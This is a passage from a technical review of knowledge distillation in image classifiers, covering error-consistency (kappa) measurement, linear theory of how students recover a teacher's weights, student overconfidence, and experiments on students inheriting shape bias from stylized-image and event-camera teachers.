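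If the accuracies differ, kappa is the copying rate multiplied by a correction. With the teacher's accuracy written p_T,

κ = c · [1 − p_T² − (1 − p_T)²] / (1 − expected)

For a teacher with 80% accuracy and a student with 70%, the correction is 0.32/0.38, or 0.84. A student that copied half of its teacher's results would have a kappa of only 0.42. The correction would be 1.11 if the teacher were copying the student, but in distillation the student learns from the teacher, so the teacher is the natural reference.

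The correction disappears if the reference classifier is right on exactly half of the images. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several networks with people on images that people get right about half the time. An experimenter with several students could similarly choose images hard enough that the teacher gets half of them right. Kappa would then equal the copying rate for every student, regardless of the student's accuracy.

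A student trained independently of the teacher will usually have a kappa with it well above 0, since some images are hard for both, so such a kappa doesn't show that a student copied the teacher. If an independent student has a kappa of 0.45 with the teacher and an equally accurate distilled student has 0.60, only the difference of 0.15 could be due to distillation.

### Uncertainty in kappa

Most studies before 2025 reported kappa as a single number. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the test set, with replacement, until they had a new set of the same size, and recalculated kappa. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the kappa values as the interval.

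In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, these intervals were about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, which is roughly the difference between people and networks in a well-known benchmark. With few images and accuracy near 0% or 100%, the estimates were also too low, because in some resampled sets one classifier got every image right or every image wrong, which gave a kappa of 0. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 images and aiming for accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

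In a reanalysis of a benchmark that compares 52 networks with people on distorted photographs, people's errors were still more consistent with one another's than with the networks'. But each network's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Many published claims that one network errs more like people than another may therefore reflect noise.

This is less of a problem for teachers and students, because running a network on more images takes little compute. For the pair with a kappa of 0.50, a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07 with 1,000 images and ±0.01 with the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The cue-conflict set is harder to enlarge, and even a very large test set wouldn't remove the variation between training runs.

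Klein and colleagues also provide a significance test, but its null hypothesis is that the two classifiers are independent. A student and teacher trained on the same photographs would almost certainly fail that test even without distillation. For a claim of inheritance, a better null hypothesis is that the distilled student and the independently trained student have the same kappa with the teacher. An experimenter can test this by repeatedly resampling the images, using the same resample for all three networks, and recording the difference between the two kappas each time.

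### Errors on cue-conflict images

A picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant has no obviously correct label. In the 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it named the shape category. Accuracy on these images is therefore the share that a classifier labels by shape, and kappa measures whether two classifiers label by shape on the same images.

That is different information from shape bias, as a made-up test with ten images shows. The teacher and two students each label four images by shape and the other six by texture:

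| | Images labelled by shape | Shape bias | Kappa with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 | |
| Student P | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Student Q | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.40 | −0.67 |

Both students match the teacher's shape bias, but student Q never classifies an image by shape when the teacher does. Perhaps the teacher responds to the outlines of animals and student Q to the outlines of vehicles.

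Counting only shape answers as correct treats different kinds of error as the same. If the teacher labels the cat picture "elephant" and the student labels it "clock", the image raises their overlap because both are wrong, even though the teacher followed the texture and the student followed neither cue. An experimenter could avoid this by calculating kappa on the three possible decisions (shape, texture or neither) instead of on right and wrong.

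### Results for networks and people

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with ten people on three kinds of altered image. These were the cue-conflict images, black silhouettes, and line drawings made by an edge detector. None of the networks had taught another. They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system. On the cue-conflict images, the average kappas were:

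| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |

Networks were more consistent with one another than people were on all three kinds of image. The highest consistency, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the line drawings, although the two networks differ in design and depth. Pairs from the same family scored higher on average, but pairs from different families were also very consistent.

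A kappa of 0.7 between a student and its teacher would not by itself be evidence of inheritance, since two networks without a teacher-student connection can also reach it. When kappa is already high without distillation, distillation also has less room to increase it.

The low kappa between networks and people is harder to interpret. People named the shape in 62% to 86% of the cue-conflict images, but ResNet-50 in only 18%. With accuracies that far apart, the highest possible kappa between ResNet-50 and a person averages about 0.12, and the observed 0.068 is more than half of that. This low kappa shows that ResNet-50 follows shape much less often than people do, which the shape-bias score had already shown. It is little evidence of whether the two would follow shape on the same images if they followed it equally often.

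In a study of stylized training, Geirhos and colleagues found that kappa with people was 0.068, 0.098 and 0.195 for networks with shape biases of 21.4%, 34.7% and 81.4%. They concluded that networks that rely on shape make more human-like errors. Here too, part of the increase may come from the ceiling on kappa, which rises as a network's share of shape answers approaches that of people. But 0.195 is still well below the 0.331 between people, so a student that inherited a strong shape bias from such a teacher would not necessarily make human errors.

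People also differ from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tested how people and networks group visual elements, the average kappa between two people was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. One pair is therefore a poor guide to the typical value, and the same could be true of a single teacher-student pair.

More recent networks have closed much of the accuracy gap with people. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 networks and 19 people on photographs with six artificial distortions, such as a mosaic of smaller pictures or a layer of geometric shapes. The distortions were meant to be unfamiliar even to networks trained on huge collections of web images. The best network averaged 67.5% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person.

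Kappa between networks and people was still low, ranging from 0 to 0.4 in the paper's main text and from 0.15 to 0.45 in a caption in its appendix. Because people were right about half the time, these values should be close to copying rates, so even the most human-like network behaved as if it copied less than half of people's results. This is better evidence of a real difference than the 2020 comparison, although it concerns distorted photographs, not conflicts between shape and texture.

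### The objection from decision variable correlation

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, argue that the 2020 kappa values are misleading because unequal accuracy lowered them between networks and people, while shared biases raised them between networks.

The biases come from averaging the probabilities of 1,000 ImageNet classes to get 16 categories. On the line drawings, this led networks to choose some categories far too often. In an extreme case, two networks that labeled every picture "clock" would both be right on the clocks and wrong on everything else, so their kappa would be 1 even if they had nothing else in common.

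To test this explanation, Qian and colleagues replaced the averaging with a simple classifier trained on each network's last hidden layer to choose among the 16 categories. Accuracy on the line drawings rose, the answers spread more evenly over the categories, and kappa between networks fell significantly. The highest kappa, 0.793, is probably inflated, because it came from these same images, on which DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 were right only 24% and 20% of the time.

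Their alternative, decision variable correlation, compares graded preferences instead of final answers. For two categories, such as cars and chairs, it works as follows:

1. Take the features that each network computes for every image in its last hidden layer and compress them to a small number of dimensions.
2. Find the direction in these features that best separates cars from chairs. An image's position along it, the decision variable, indicates how strongly the features favour one category.
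3. Within each category, correlate the two networks' decision variables across images, correct for noise, and average the results over all pairs of categories.

The correlation is high if both networks rate the same cars as chair-like, even if neither mislabels any of them. Shifting all of a network's decisions towards "chair" leaves the correlation unchanged.

Qian and colleagues applied the method to 43 networks and to recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. When they used the trained classifier to produce answers from the same data, kappa was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. The gap between networks and monkeys remained, but the networks were no longer much more consistent with one another than the monkeys were. This suggests that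 the high consistency between networks depends partly on how researchers turn their outputs into answers. It doesn't overturn the 2020 results for people, because the study used two monkeys and 3,200 computer-generated scenes and included no human answers.

Decision variable correlation removes bias, which could be a disadvantage for studying distillation. If a teacher labels too many animals "dog" and its student learns to do the same, the student has inherited that bias, but decision variable correlation would miss it. The method also uses a decision rule that the experimenter fits afterwards, so it could miss differences in how two networks use similar features in their own outputs. Kappa on the original 1,000 classes avoids the bias that comes from converting classes into categories. On the 16-category test, reporting both measures would make sense.

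### Why a high kappa is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe high error consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting methods that always produce the same output but use different steps. Two classifiers could likewise make identical errors while using different cues.

With image classifiers, the more common reason is probably that some images are harder than others. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that a network's kappa with a group of people is a rescaled covariance between its correct answers and the share of people who get each image right, so it measures whether the same images are difficult for both. Suppose half of a test set is sharp and half is badly blurred, and two classifiers are each right on 90% of the sharp images and 10% of the blurred ones. Even if their errors within each half are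 unrelated, their kappa over the whole set is 0.64. The LAION-C values may include some of this effect, because Li and colleagues appear to have calculated kappa over mild and severe distortions together. Calculating kappa separately for each level of difficulty and averaging the results would reduce the problem.

Ordinary photographs also vary in difficulty, in ways that are harder to separate. Cue-conflict images are more informative here because a network that relies on textures such as fur and one that relies on outlines should give different answers to the same image.

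A student may share its teacher's strategy without having a high kappa. For example, a small student might use exactly its teacher's cues but detect them less reliably, which would lower both its accuracy and its kappa. A low kappa is therefore evidence against a shared strategy only if the maximum attainable kappa was much higher.

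## Theory: when matching a teacher's outputs fixes the cues a student uses

A student could reproduce its teacher's answers on most ordinary photographs using either shape or texture, so it isn't obvious why the student should learn to prefer shape. Ojha and colleagues propose an explanation that holds exactly for linear classifiers. Real networks depart from this explanation in several ways that affect what a student is likely to inherit.

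### Recovering a linear teacher

A linear classifier for two classes represents an image as m numbers, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant offset. The total is the logit, and its sign determines the predicted class. A teacher of this kind has m weights and one offset, so m + 1 numbers describe it completely.

An independent student learns from each image only which side of zero the logit should be on. That is an inequality, and many different sets of weights usually satisfy all of the inequalities at once. A distilled student has to match the value of the teacher's logit:

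w_S · x + b_S = w_T · x + b_T

For each image x, this is one linear equation in m + 1 unknowns, the student's weights w_S and its offset b_S. With m + 1 images, the equations have exactly one solution if none of them follows from the others. The teacher's weights and offset satisfy every equation, so they must be that solution. The student then gives the same output as the teacher on every image, including cue-conflict images unlike any in its training.

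The student can be trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its logits. With two classes and a temperature of 1, a probability p corresponds to a logit of log(p/(1 − p)). With more classes, the probabilities determine the differences between the logits, and only those differences affect the decision. As *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) explains, keeping k probabilities for an image gives k − 1 linear constraints on the teacher. Storing only the few largest probabilities to save space therefore discards most of the constraints.

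### An example with two cues

Suppose an image has only two features, shape and texture, and each runs from −1 (like an elephant) to 1 (like a cat). The teacher's logit is 0.8 × shape + 0.2 × texture, so it relies mainly on shape. A student with the weights reversed relies mainly on texture:

| Image | Shape | Texture | Teacher's logit | Texture-based student's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
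| Ordinary elephant | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cat with faint fur | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cat with elephant skin | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

On the ordinary cat and elephant images, any student whose two weights add up to 1 matches the teacher perfectly. This includes the texture-based student, even though it gives the opposite answer to the teacher's on the conflict image. More ordinary images of this kind wouldn't rule out the texture-based student, because each one only requires the weights to add up to 1.

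The cat with faint fur has a teacher logit of 0.9. The only weights that match this logit and those of the two ordinary images are 0.8 and 0.2, with an offset of 0. Both cues in the faint-fur image still indicate a cat, but one is weaker than the other, which is enough to determine the weights.

The label "cat" would not have the same effect, because the texture-based student already labels the faint-furred cat correctly. Training on labels would still lead to some balance between shape and texture, but that balance would not depend on the teacher.

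Without the third image, the result depends on how the student trains. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) analysed linear students that learn from soft labels by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They left out the offset, so a teacher with d features has d weights. If the student starts with all its weights at zero and sees at least d independent images, it recovers the teacher exactly.

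With fewer images, the student learns the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space that the images span. Each update adds multiples of the training images to the student's weights, so the weights stay in that space. In the example, the two ordinary images span a single line, along which shape and texture are equal. Projecting the teacher's weights onto this line gives a weight of 0.5 for shape and 0.5 for texture. The student's logit for the cat with elephant skin is therefore 0, so it hasn't inherited the teacher's preference between shape and texture.

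Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, extended the result to students that start from any weights w₀:

final weights = w₀ + P(w_T − w₀)

P is the projection onto the space of the training images. Training doesn't change the part of the student's weights that lies outside that space. A student that starts with weights of 0 for shape and 0.6 for texture gains 0.2 on each from the ordinary images and becomes the texture-based student in the table. It still prefers texture after training, even though its outputs on those images perfectly match those of a shape-based teacher.

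Phuong and Lampert trained linear students on 100 images of handwritten zeros and ones, each with 784 pixels, and then added random weights in directions that the images didn't cover. All of these students fitted the teacher equally well on the training images, but on new digits, students with larger random additions generally disagreed with it more often.

### Nonlinear networks

A real image classifier isn't linear in its pixels, and it usually has far more weights than there are training images, so we can't tell whether a student will recover its teacher by counting equations. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether students can do so using random inputs with random labels, which a teacher can only memorize. They trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of the inputs and tested them on the rest. Since the data had no pattern,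 a student could beat chance on the rest only by using information in the soft labels.

Linear students recovered the teacher once they had about as many training inputs as features, as the argument predicts. Students with one hidden layer could also reach 100% accuracy on the inputs they hadn't seen, sometimes in a sudden jump during training. With too few soft labels, they settled on a different solution that memorized the labels and transferred only part of the teacher's knowledge. A student can therefore match its teacher closely on the training images without having learned the teacher's function.

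The evidence from larger models is weaker. A student based on the language model GPT-2, trained on 80% of its teacher's memorized sequences, classified 65.2% of the rest correctly, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Behrens and Zdeborová found no setting in which this student fully recovered the teacher. All these experiments used synthetic data, and the student usually had the same architecture as the teacher, which makes recovery easier.

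### Capacity and architecture

The linear argument also assumes that the student can represent whatever the teacher uses. Suppose the student in the two-cue example can't detect shape, and has a single weight for texture and no offset. A weight of 1 matches the teacher on the two ordinary images. A student that could detect shape would learn about it from the cat with faint fur. But adding that image to this student's training set raises its least-squares weight to 1.09, because relying slightly more on texture is the only way it can get closer to the teacher's output of 0.9.

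*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses a similar mismatch in distillation on images altered to cause errors. In its model, the teacher performs well but is a bad match for the student because it uses a feature that the student cannot represent.

It's unclear how often capacity is such a hard limit in practice. In experiments with language models, *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) found that narrower students levelled off at a higher loss. But six broad concepts, such as whether a text was in French, could still be read from the internal features of even the narrowest student, and accuracy changed by only 1.27 percentage points on average. If shape is a similarly broad property in images, a small student might keep it and lose finer detail. For image classifiers, *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that distilled students had an average of about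 60 active features per image, close to their teachers' 59, while students trained without a teacher had 71. The similar counts don't show that distilled students use the same features as their teachers.

A different architecture can be a problem even for a large student. Ojha and colleagues compared the internal features of teachers and students on 100 ImageNet images. When a ResNet-50 taught the smaller ResNet-18, distillation made the corresponding layers more alike. When the transformer Swin-Tiny taught ResNet-18, the distilled student's layers were about as unlike the teacher's as the independent student's were, except at the output. One would expect this if the student learned to match the teacher's outputs using different internal features.

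Two networks can also resemble each other in their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a theoretical argument by Cloud and colleagues that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher even when trained on unrelated data. The paper's own experiments with language models found transfer without shared starting weights or a shared architecture, so shared starting weights may help but aren't necessary. A student smaller than its teacher can't have the same starting weights.

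### True labels in the loss

Most distilled students also train on the true labels, which can distort what they learn about cues. Suppose training weights the teacher's outputs and the labels equally, at a temperature of 1. The student's best output for each image is then halfway between the teacher's probability and the label. With a label of 100% cat, that is 86.55% for the ordinary cat, where the teacher gives 73.1%, and 85.55% for the cat with faint fur, where the teacher gives 71.1%.

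A student that meets these targets has weights of 1.69 for shape and 0.17 for texture, a ratio of about 10 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the teacher. Adding the label makes the student less sensitive to texture because the label is "cat" however faint the fur is.

The result reverses if the third image has full fur but a faint outline, with a shape of 0.5 and a texture of 1. The same calculation gives weights of 0.65 for shape and 1.21 for texture, so the student prefers texture even though its teacher is shape-based. Without the true labels, the student would have learned the teacher's exact weights from either version of the third image. Independent ResNets learn to prefer texture from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the labels probably pull a distilled student toward texture too.

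### A check on handwritten digits

Ojha and colleagues tested whether a nonlinear student reconstructs its teacher's decision boundary, the border between the inputs a network assigns to different classes. They trained the teacher on three versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: the original greyscale set; MNIST-Color, which has randomly coloured backgrounds; and MNIST-M, which has digits pasted onto patches of natural photographs. They trained the students only on the greyscale digits.

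To compare two networks, they picked three images at random and considered the plane through them, in which every point is a blend of the three. Both networks classified points across the plane, and the score measured how far their class regions overlapped, with 1 for identical regions. The averages over 50 such planes were:

| Test images | Independent | Output matching | Hint | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
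| MNIST (greyscale) | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| MNIST-Color | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| MNIST-M | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

On the greyscale digits, distillation made almost no difference, because the independent student's boundary was already close to the teacher's. On the coloured digits, matching the outputs raised the similarity from 0.416 to 0.671, and matching a middle layer (Hint) raised it to 0.798. The contrastive method, CRD, had little effect. A test on familiar images would not have shown most of what the students learned from the teacher.

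The result goes beyond what the linear argument predicts. The background of a greyscale digit is always black, so a linear student would learn nothing from these images about how the teacher responds to a coloured background. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the teacher had learned to rely on something common to all three versions, such as the digit's shape, and that the student acquired this from the teacher's responses to greyscale digits. That is plausible, but the scores don't show which cue the student uses. A student whose teacher was trained only on greyscale digits would be a useful control for the general effect of soft labels.

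The conditions also made the student's task easier than that of most students of ImageNet teachers. The teacher and student shared an architecture with two convolutional layers, and the output-matching student was trained with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's outputs and 0.1 on the labels, at a temperature of 8.

### Exaggerated confidence

Even under favourable conditions, students don't match their teachers exactly. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's chosen class for each image, after converting them to the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)). If a student matched its teacher exactly, the two values would be equal for every image.

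Instead, where the teacher had low confidence, the student's was usually even lower. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted a line relating the student's confidence to the teacher's on the quarter of images where the teacher was least confident. A slope above 1 means that the student's confidence falls faster than the teacher's. On test images, the slope was above 1 in all 18 combinations of image dataset, networks and training settings, ranging from 1.03 to 1.60. On the images used to train the student to match the teacher, it was still above 1 in 13 of the 18 and reached 1.97 when one ResNet-50 was distilled into another.

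Limited capacity can't explain this, because the effect also appeared when teacher and student had the same architecture. The true labels can't explain it either, because Nagarajan and colleagues left them out of the student's loss except on ImageNet. Training for about twice as long didn't remove the effect in the two cases they tried.

They trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, which learns some patterns in the data faster than others. In linear regression, the speed depends on how much the training images vary in a given direction, as measured by a number λ. After training for a time t from zero weights, the network has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the distance to its final weight in that direction. A student that learns from a teacher stopped at time T is aiming at weights that already fall short, so the fractions multiply:

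student's fraction = (1 − exp(−λt)) × (1 − exp(−λT))

After both networks train for 3 units of time, the teacher has covered 95% of the distance in a strong direction (λ = 1) and 26% in a weak one (λ = 0.1), while the student has covered 90% and 7%. When the teacher had covered 90% in the strong direction, it had covered 21% in the weak one, compared with the student's 7%. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that whenever the two networks have made equal progress in a stronger direction, the student is behind in a weaker one.

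They found the same pattern in most of the pairs of directions they checked in small neural networks. To connect this pattern with the networks' confidence, they mislabeled some training images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Networks learn wrong labels mostly through weak directions. The teacher had low confidence on the mislabeled images and its student had even less, as the explanation predicts. With 20% of the labels randomly changed, a student with the teacher's architecture scored 72.7% on test images against the teacher's 69.8%, so deviating from the teacher can improve accuracy.

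This explanation is incomplete. In a linear model, the student should catch up if it trains for long enough. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may have needed much more training, or may have settled on a solution that never fits the teacher precisely. Their measurements also cover only the teacher's top class, so they don't show how well students learn the ranking of the other classes.

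Exaggerated confidence doesn't by itself change which cues a student prefers. Doubling both weights in the two-cue example doubles every logit and leaves every decision the same. Slower learning of weak directions is a bigger concern, because the direction that separates the cues may well be weak. For the two ordinary images and the cat with faint fur, λ is about 50 times larger in the direction where shape and texture rise together than in the direction where one rises as the other falls. If a student learned the strong direction fully but got only halfway in the weak one, its weights would be about 0.68 and 0.34. It would inherit a weaker preference for shape, with a logit of 0.34 on the cat with elephant skin instead of the teacher's 0.6.

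Nagarajan and colleagues found that students corrected some of their teachers' errors and made new ones. The images on which students were less confident than their teachers were roughly those that one or both misclassified.

### What to expect from experiments

If this account is right, softer labels should transfer more of a teacher's preference, because differences between confident answers are hard to learn. A teacher with weights of 6.4 and 1.6 has the same preference as the one in the example but is much more confident. Its probabilities for the ordinary cat and the cat with faint fur differ by only 0.04 percentage points at temperature 1, but by 2.3 points at temperature 4. In one of Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, where small transformers learned modular addition, students matched their teachers' function at temperature 10, but at 0.1 their performance no longer depended on the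 teacher. More softening isn't always better, because very high temperatures make all the probabilities nearly equal.

Giving the teacher's outputs more weight in training should also increase transfer, at least if the labels favour texture. Transfer should be greater when the student's architecture resembles the teacher's. Convolutional teachers should therefore pass on more of their shape bias to convolutional students than transformer teachers do, even if both groups of students are equally accurate.

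Finally, transfer should depend on how often and how much shape and texture cues differ in the student's training images. In ordinary photographs, blur, shadow and unusual surfaces make the cues differ, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose the cat with faint fur had a texture of 0.98 instead of 0.5. The teacher's logit would be 0.996 and the texture-based student's 0.984, so a matching error of about 0.01 would hide the difference. An experimenter could test this prediction by adding the same images with weakened texture to the training sets of both the distilled student and the independent student.

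## Experiments with convolutional teachers and convolutional students

If a student can learn a preference for shape from ordinary photographs, the effect should be easiest to find when teacher and student are both convolutional networks. Ojha and colleagues published the most direct test in 2022, and a second group published one with a very different teacher in 2026. Students became more shape-biased in both studies, but the largest increases are harder to interpret because they came with large losses of accuracy.

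### A teacher trained on stylized images

Ojha and colleagues' teacher was a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, with a shape bias of about 0.81. The student was a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, which has a shape bias of about 0.21 when trained without a teacher. The student's training images were all ordinary ImageNet photographs.

They tried three kinds of distillation, each with a lower and a higher weight on the teacher, and trained two students per setting:

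| Student | Shape bias, lower weight | Accuracy, lower weight | Shape bias, higher weight | Accuracy, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 0.26 | 70.65% | 0.50 | 61.45% |
| Middle-layer matching (Hint) | 0.22 | 70.45% | 0.24 | 68.82% |
| Contrastive matching (CRD) | 0.24 | 69.96% | 0.25 | 69.56% |

The independent student's accuracy was 70.04% and the teacher's was 60.18%. Output matching with the higher weight closed nearly half of the gap in shape bias between the independent student and the teacher. Every other setting closed less than a tenth of it. A transformer teacher in the same tests had almost no effect.

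The published weights for the two output-matching settings are probably swapped. The appendix gives the "lower" setting a weight of 0.9 on the teacher and 0.1 on the true labels, and gives the "higher" setting the reverse. The student with a shape bias of 0.50 was about as inaccurate as its teacher, which makes sense if the teacher influenced its training much more than the labels did. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both settings.

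The weights also make it hard to compare the three methods. The two weights for contrastive matching were 0.8 and 1.2, so the small difference between shape biases of 0.24 and 0.25 is weak evidence of what a much stronger contrastive loss would do. The test of middle-layer matching was fairer because its weight increased from 0.2 to 100. Its shape bias still reached only 0.24, and the error bar of 0.02 is nearly as large as the gain.

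### Accuracy and the score of 0.50

The student with the largest gain in shape bias also lost almost nine percentage points of accuracy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports a strong negative correlation between shape bias and accuracy on ordinary test images. AlexNet, which is much less accurate than ResNet-18, had a shape bias of 0.43 in the 2018 tests without any teacher. A ResNet-18 with 61% accuracy might therefore score well above 0.21 for reasons unrelated to its teacher's preference.

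A general loss of ability can't be the whole explanation, though. If the student had become equally worse at recognizing both cues, the ratio of shape to texture decisions would have stayed the same. For shape bias to rise from 0.21 to 0.50 without more shape decisions, texture decisions would have to fall by almost three quarters. The student made more shape decisions, far fewer texture decisions, or some combination of the two. Ojha and colleagues report only the ratio, so we can't tell which.

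The output-matching student with the lower weight is better evidence in one respect, because lower accuracy can't explain its increased shape bias. Its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.26 while its accuracy also rose slightly, from 70.04% to 70.65%. But this small gain in shape bias, though larger than the variation of about 0.01 between the two training runs, isn't much larger than the uncertainty from having only 1,200 conflict images.

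### Two controls from a test of colour

Distillation might also raise shape bias regardless of the teacher's own bias. Ojha and colleagues did not address this possibility in their shape experiment, but they did in a similar experiment on colour. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so that it learned to ignore such changes. They then used it to teach ResNet-18 students on photographs without these changes, and counted how often each network predicted the same class for a photograph before and after its colours changed.

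The teacher gave the same answer for 92.5% of images and the independent student for 71.3%. As a control, they trained more students with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the teacher:

| Student | Colour-trained teacher | Ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| Middle-layer matching (Hint) | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Contrastive matching (CRD) | 79.4% | 71.3% |

Output matching improved the student by about 11 points with the colour-trained teacher and by about 3 with the ordinary one, so roughly a quarter of the improvement came from distillation in general and the rest depended on the teacher's training. The whole gain from contrastive matching also depended on the teacher's training. The small gain from middle-layer matching did not, though it could have been mistaken for weak inheritance without the ordinary teacher as a control. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference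 in output matching, because the two teachers' students were almost equally accurate, at 71.01% and 70.98%.

The second control, soft labels made without a teacher, had only a marginal effect on colour stability. These labels rank the wrong classes at random, so they isolate the effect of softness. The ordinary teacher is the stricter control because its labels also rank the wrong classes sensibly, for example by placing fox above elephant for an image of a cat. This ranking might make a student more stable even if the teacher has no special tolerance of colour changes.

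The shape experiment included neither control. Ojha and colleagues had already trained ResNet-18 students with an ordinary ResNet-50 for other tests, so a rough version of the first control would have required only running those students on the cue-conflict images. A proper control for the score of 0.50 would need a new student with a weight of 0.9 on an ordinary teacher, because the existing students gave equal weight to the labels and the teacher.

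The colour experiment also suggests why middle-layer matching had so little effect on shape bias. When the students matched later layers of the teacher, up to its output scores, their answers became more stable under colour changes, probably because fewer layers could differ from the teacher's. Middle-layer matching also did not pass on tolerance of random cropping or small shifts, while output and contrastive matching improved both. The cropping result is less clear, because output matching raised accuracy by almost four points in that test.

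### A teacher trained on event-camera recordings

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel rather than whole pictures, so a plain wall produces no signal, but contours and textured surfaces do when they move across the sensor. The recordings therefore emphasize edges but keep some texture.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used distillation to find out what networks learn from such recordings. They trained an image network to match an event network and then tested the image network, because researchers have few tests for networks that take event data as input and many for networks that take photographs.

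They relied on N-ImageNet, a dataset whose creators showed each ImageNet picture on a monitor and recorded the screen with an event camera. Every recording has a matching photograph. During distillation, the teacher processes the recording while the student processes the photograph, and the student learns to give the teacher's answer. The loss is:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(true label, student on altered photograph) + α · T² · KL(teacher on recording ‖ student on plain photograph)

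The altered photograph is randomly cropped and distorted, sometimes with a patch erased, and the plain one is a central crop. The temperature T was 3. In the main experiment α was 0.2, so the label term had a weight of 0.8 and the teacher term a weight of 0.2 × T² = 1.8. A second student trained with α = 1, which removes the true labels.

Both teacher and student were ResNet-34s. The teacher, a published network, classified 48.43% of the N-ImageNet test recordings correctly, far below the 73.90% that an independent ResNet-34 reached on photographs. The main student reached 69.70%, and the student trained without labels reached 53.50%.

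On the cue-conflict test, the independent student had a shape bias of 0.212, the main student 0.375 and the student without labels 0.487. As in the stylized experiment, the student's preference for shape grew with the weight on the teacher. But the main student still followed texture in five out of every eight decisions that matched either cue, so it is texture-biased by this measure.

### Comparison with other teachers

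Kihara and colleagues trained four more students with the same temperature and weighting but different teachers. Each teacher was a ResNet-34 trained on a different kind of image: colour photographs, greyscale photographs, photographs reduced to pure black and white, or edge maps. The Canny method produced the edge maps by finding places where brightness changes sharply and drawing them as thin lines.

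The last column below gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet classes:

| Teacher's input | Student's shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.212 | 73.90% | 23.7% |
| Colour photographs | 0.214 | 74.72% | 24.4% |
| Greyscale photographs | 0.251 | 74.60% | 25.6% |
| Black-and-white photographs | 0.284 | 64.81% | 23.5% |
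| Edge maps | 0.270 | 71.15% | 27.9% |
| Event recordings | 0.375 | 69.70% | 28.1% |
| Event recordings, no labels | 0.487 | 53.50% | 24.5% |

The student of the ordinary teacher is the control that the stylized experiment lacked. Its shape bias was almost the same as the independent student's, so in this setting soft labels from a teacher with no special preference for shape didn't increase the student's shape bias. This makes it more likely that the increase in the stylized experiment also came from the particular teacher, although the weight on the teacher was much lower here than for the student that reached 0.50.

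Not all of the control students were trained the same way as the event student. Students of the colour, greyscale and black-and-white teachers used a learning rate of 0.00075, compared with 0.002 for the event student. The greyscale and black-and-white students also appear to have received altered images themselves during distillation, so their results may not be due to distillation alone. The edge-map student is the better comparison because it used exactly the same training recipe as the event student.

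Removing colour from the test photographs lowered the independent student's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points for both the event student and the greyscale student. A teacher that receives no colour information seems to be enough to make a student depend less on colour. But the greyscale student's shape bias rose only to 0.251, so the absence of colour explains little of the event student's shift towards shape.

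The event student seems to have learned something about shape, rather than merely having stopped recognizing some textures. The shape-bias ratio can't distinguish between these explanations, but accuracy on drawings helps to. The event student classified 28.1% of the drawings correctly, 4.4 points more than the independent student, despite being less accurate on photographs. Failing to recognize some textures would not explain that improvement. The event student was also better on black-and-white photographs (49.0% against 41.4%), edge maps and silhouettes.

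The evidence is weaker for the student without labels. It has the highest shape bias of the distilled students, but it classified only slightly more drawings correctly than the independent student and far fewer black-and-white photographs (34.9% against 41.4%). Much of the increase in its shape bias could come from recognizing fewer textures. It also trained only on plain central crops, whereas the independent student trained on heavily altered photographs. Removing these alterations could by itself change which cues a network uses, and the study has no student trained only on an ordinary teacher's soft labels for comparison.

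### Edge maps and event recordings

The edge-map student classified drawings as well as the event student, but its shape bias was only 0.270. If the event student's shape bias came simply from having a teacher that takes edges as input, the edge-map student's should have been similar.

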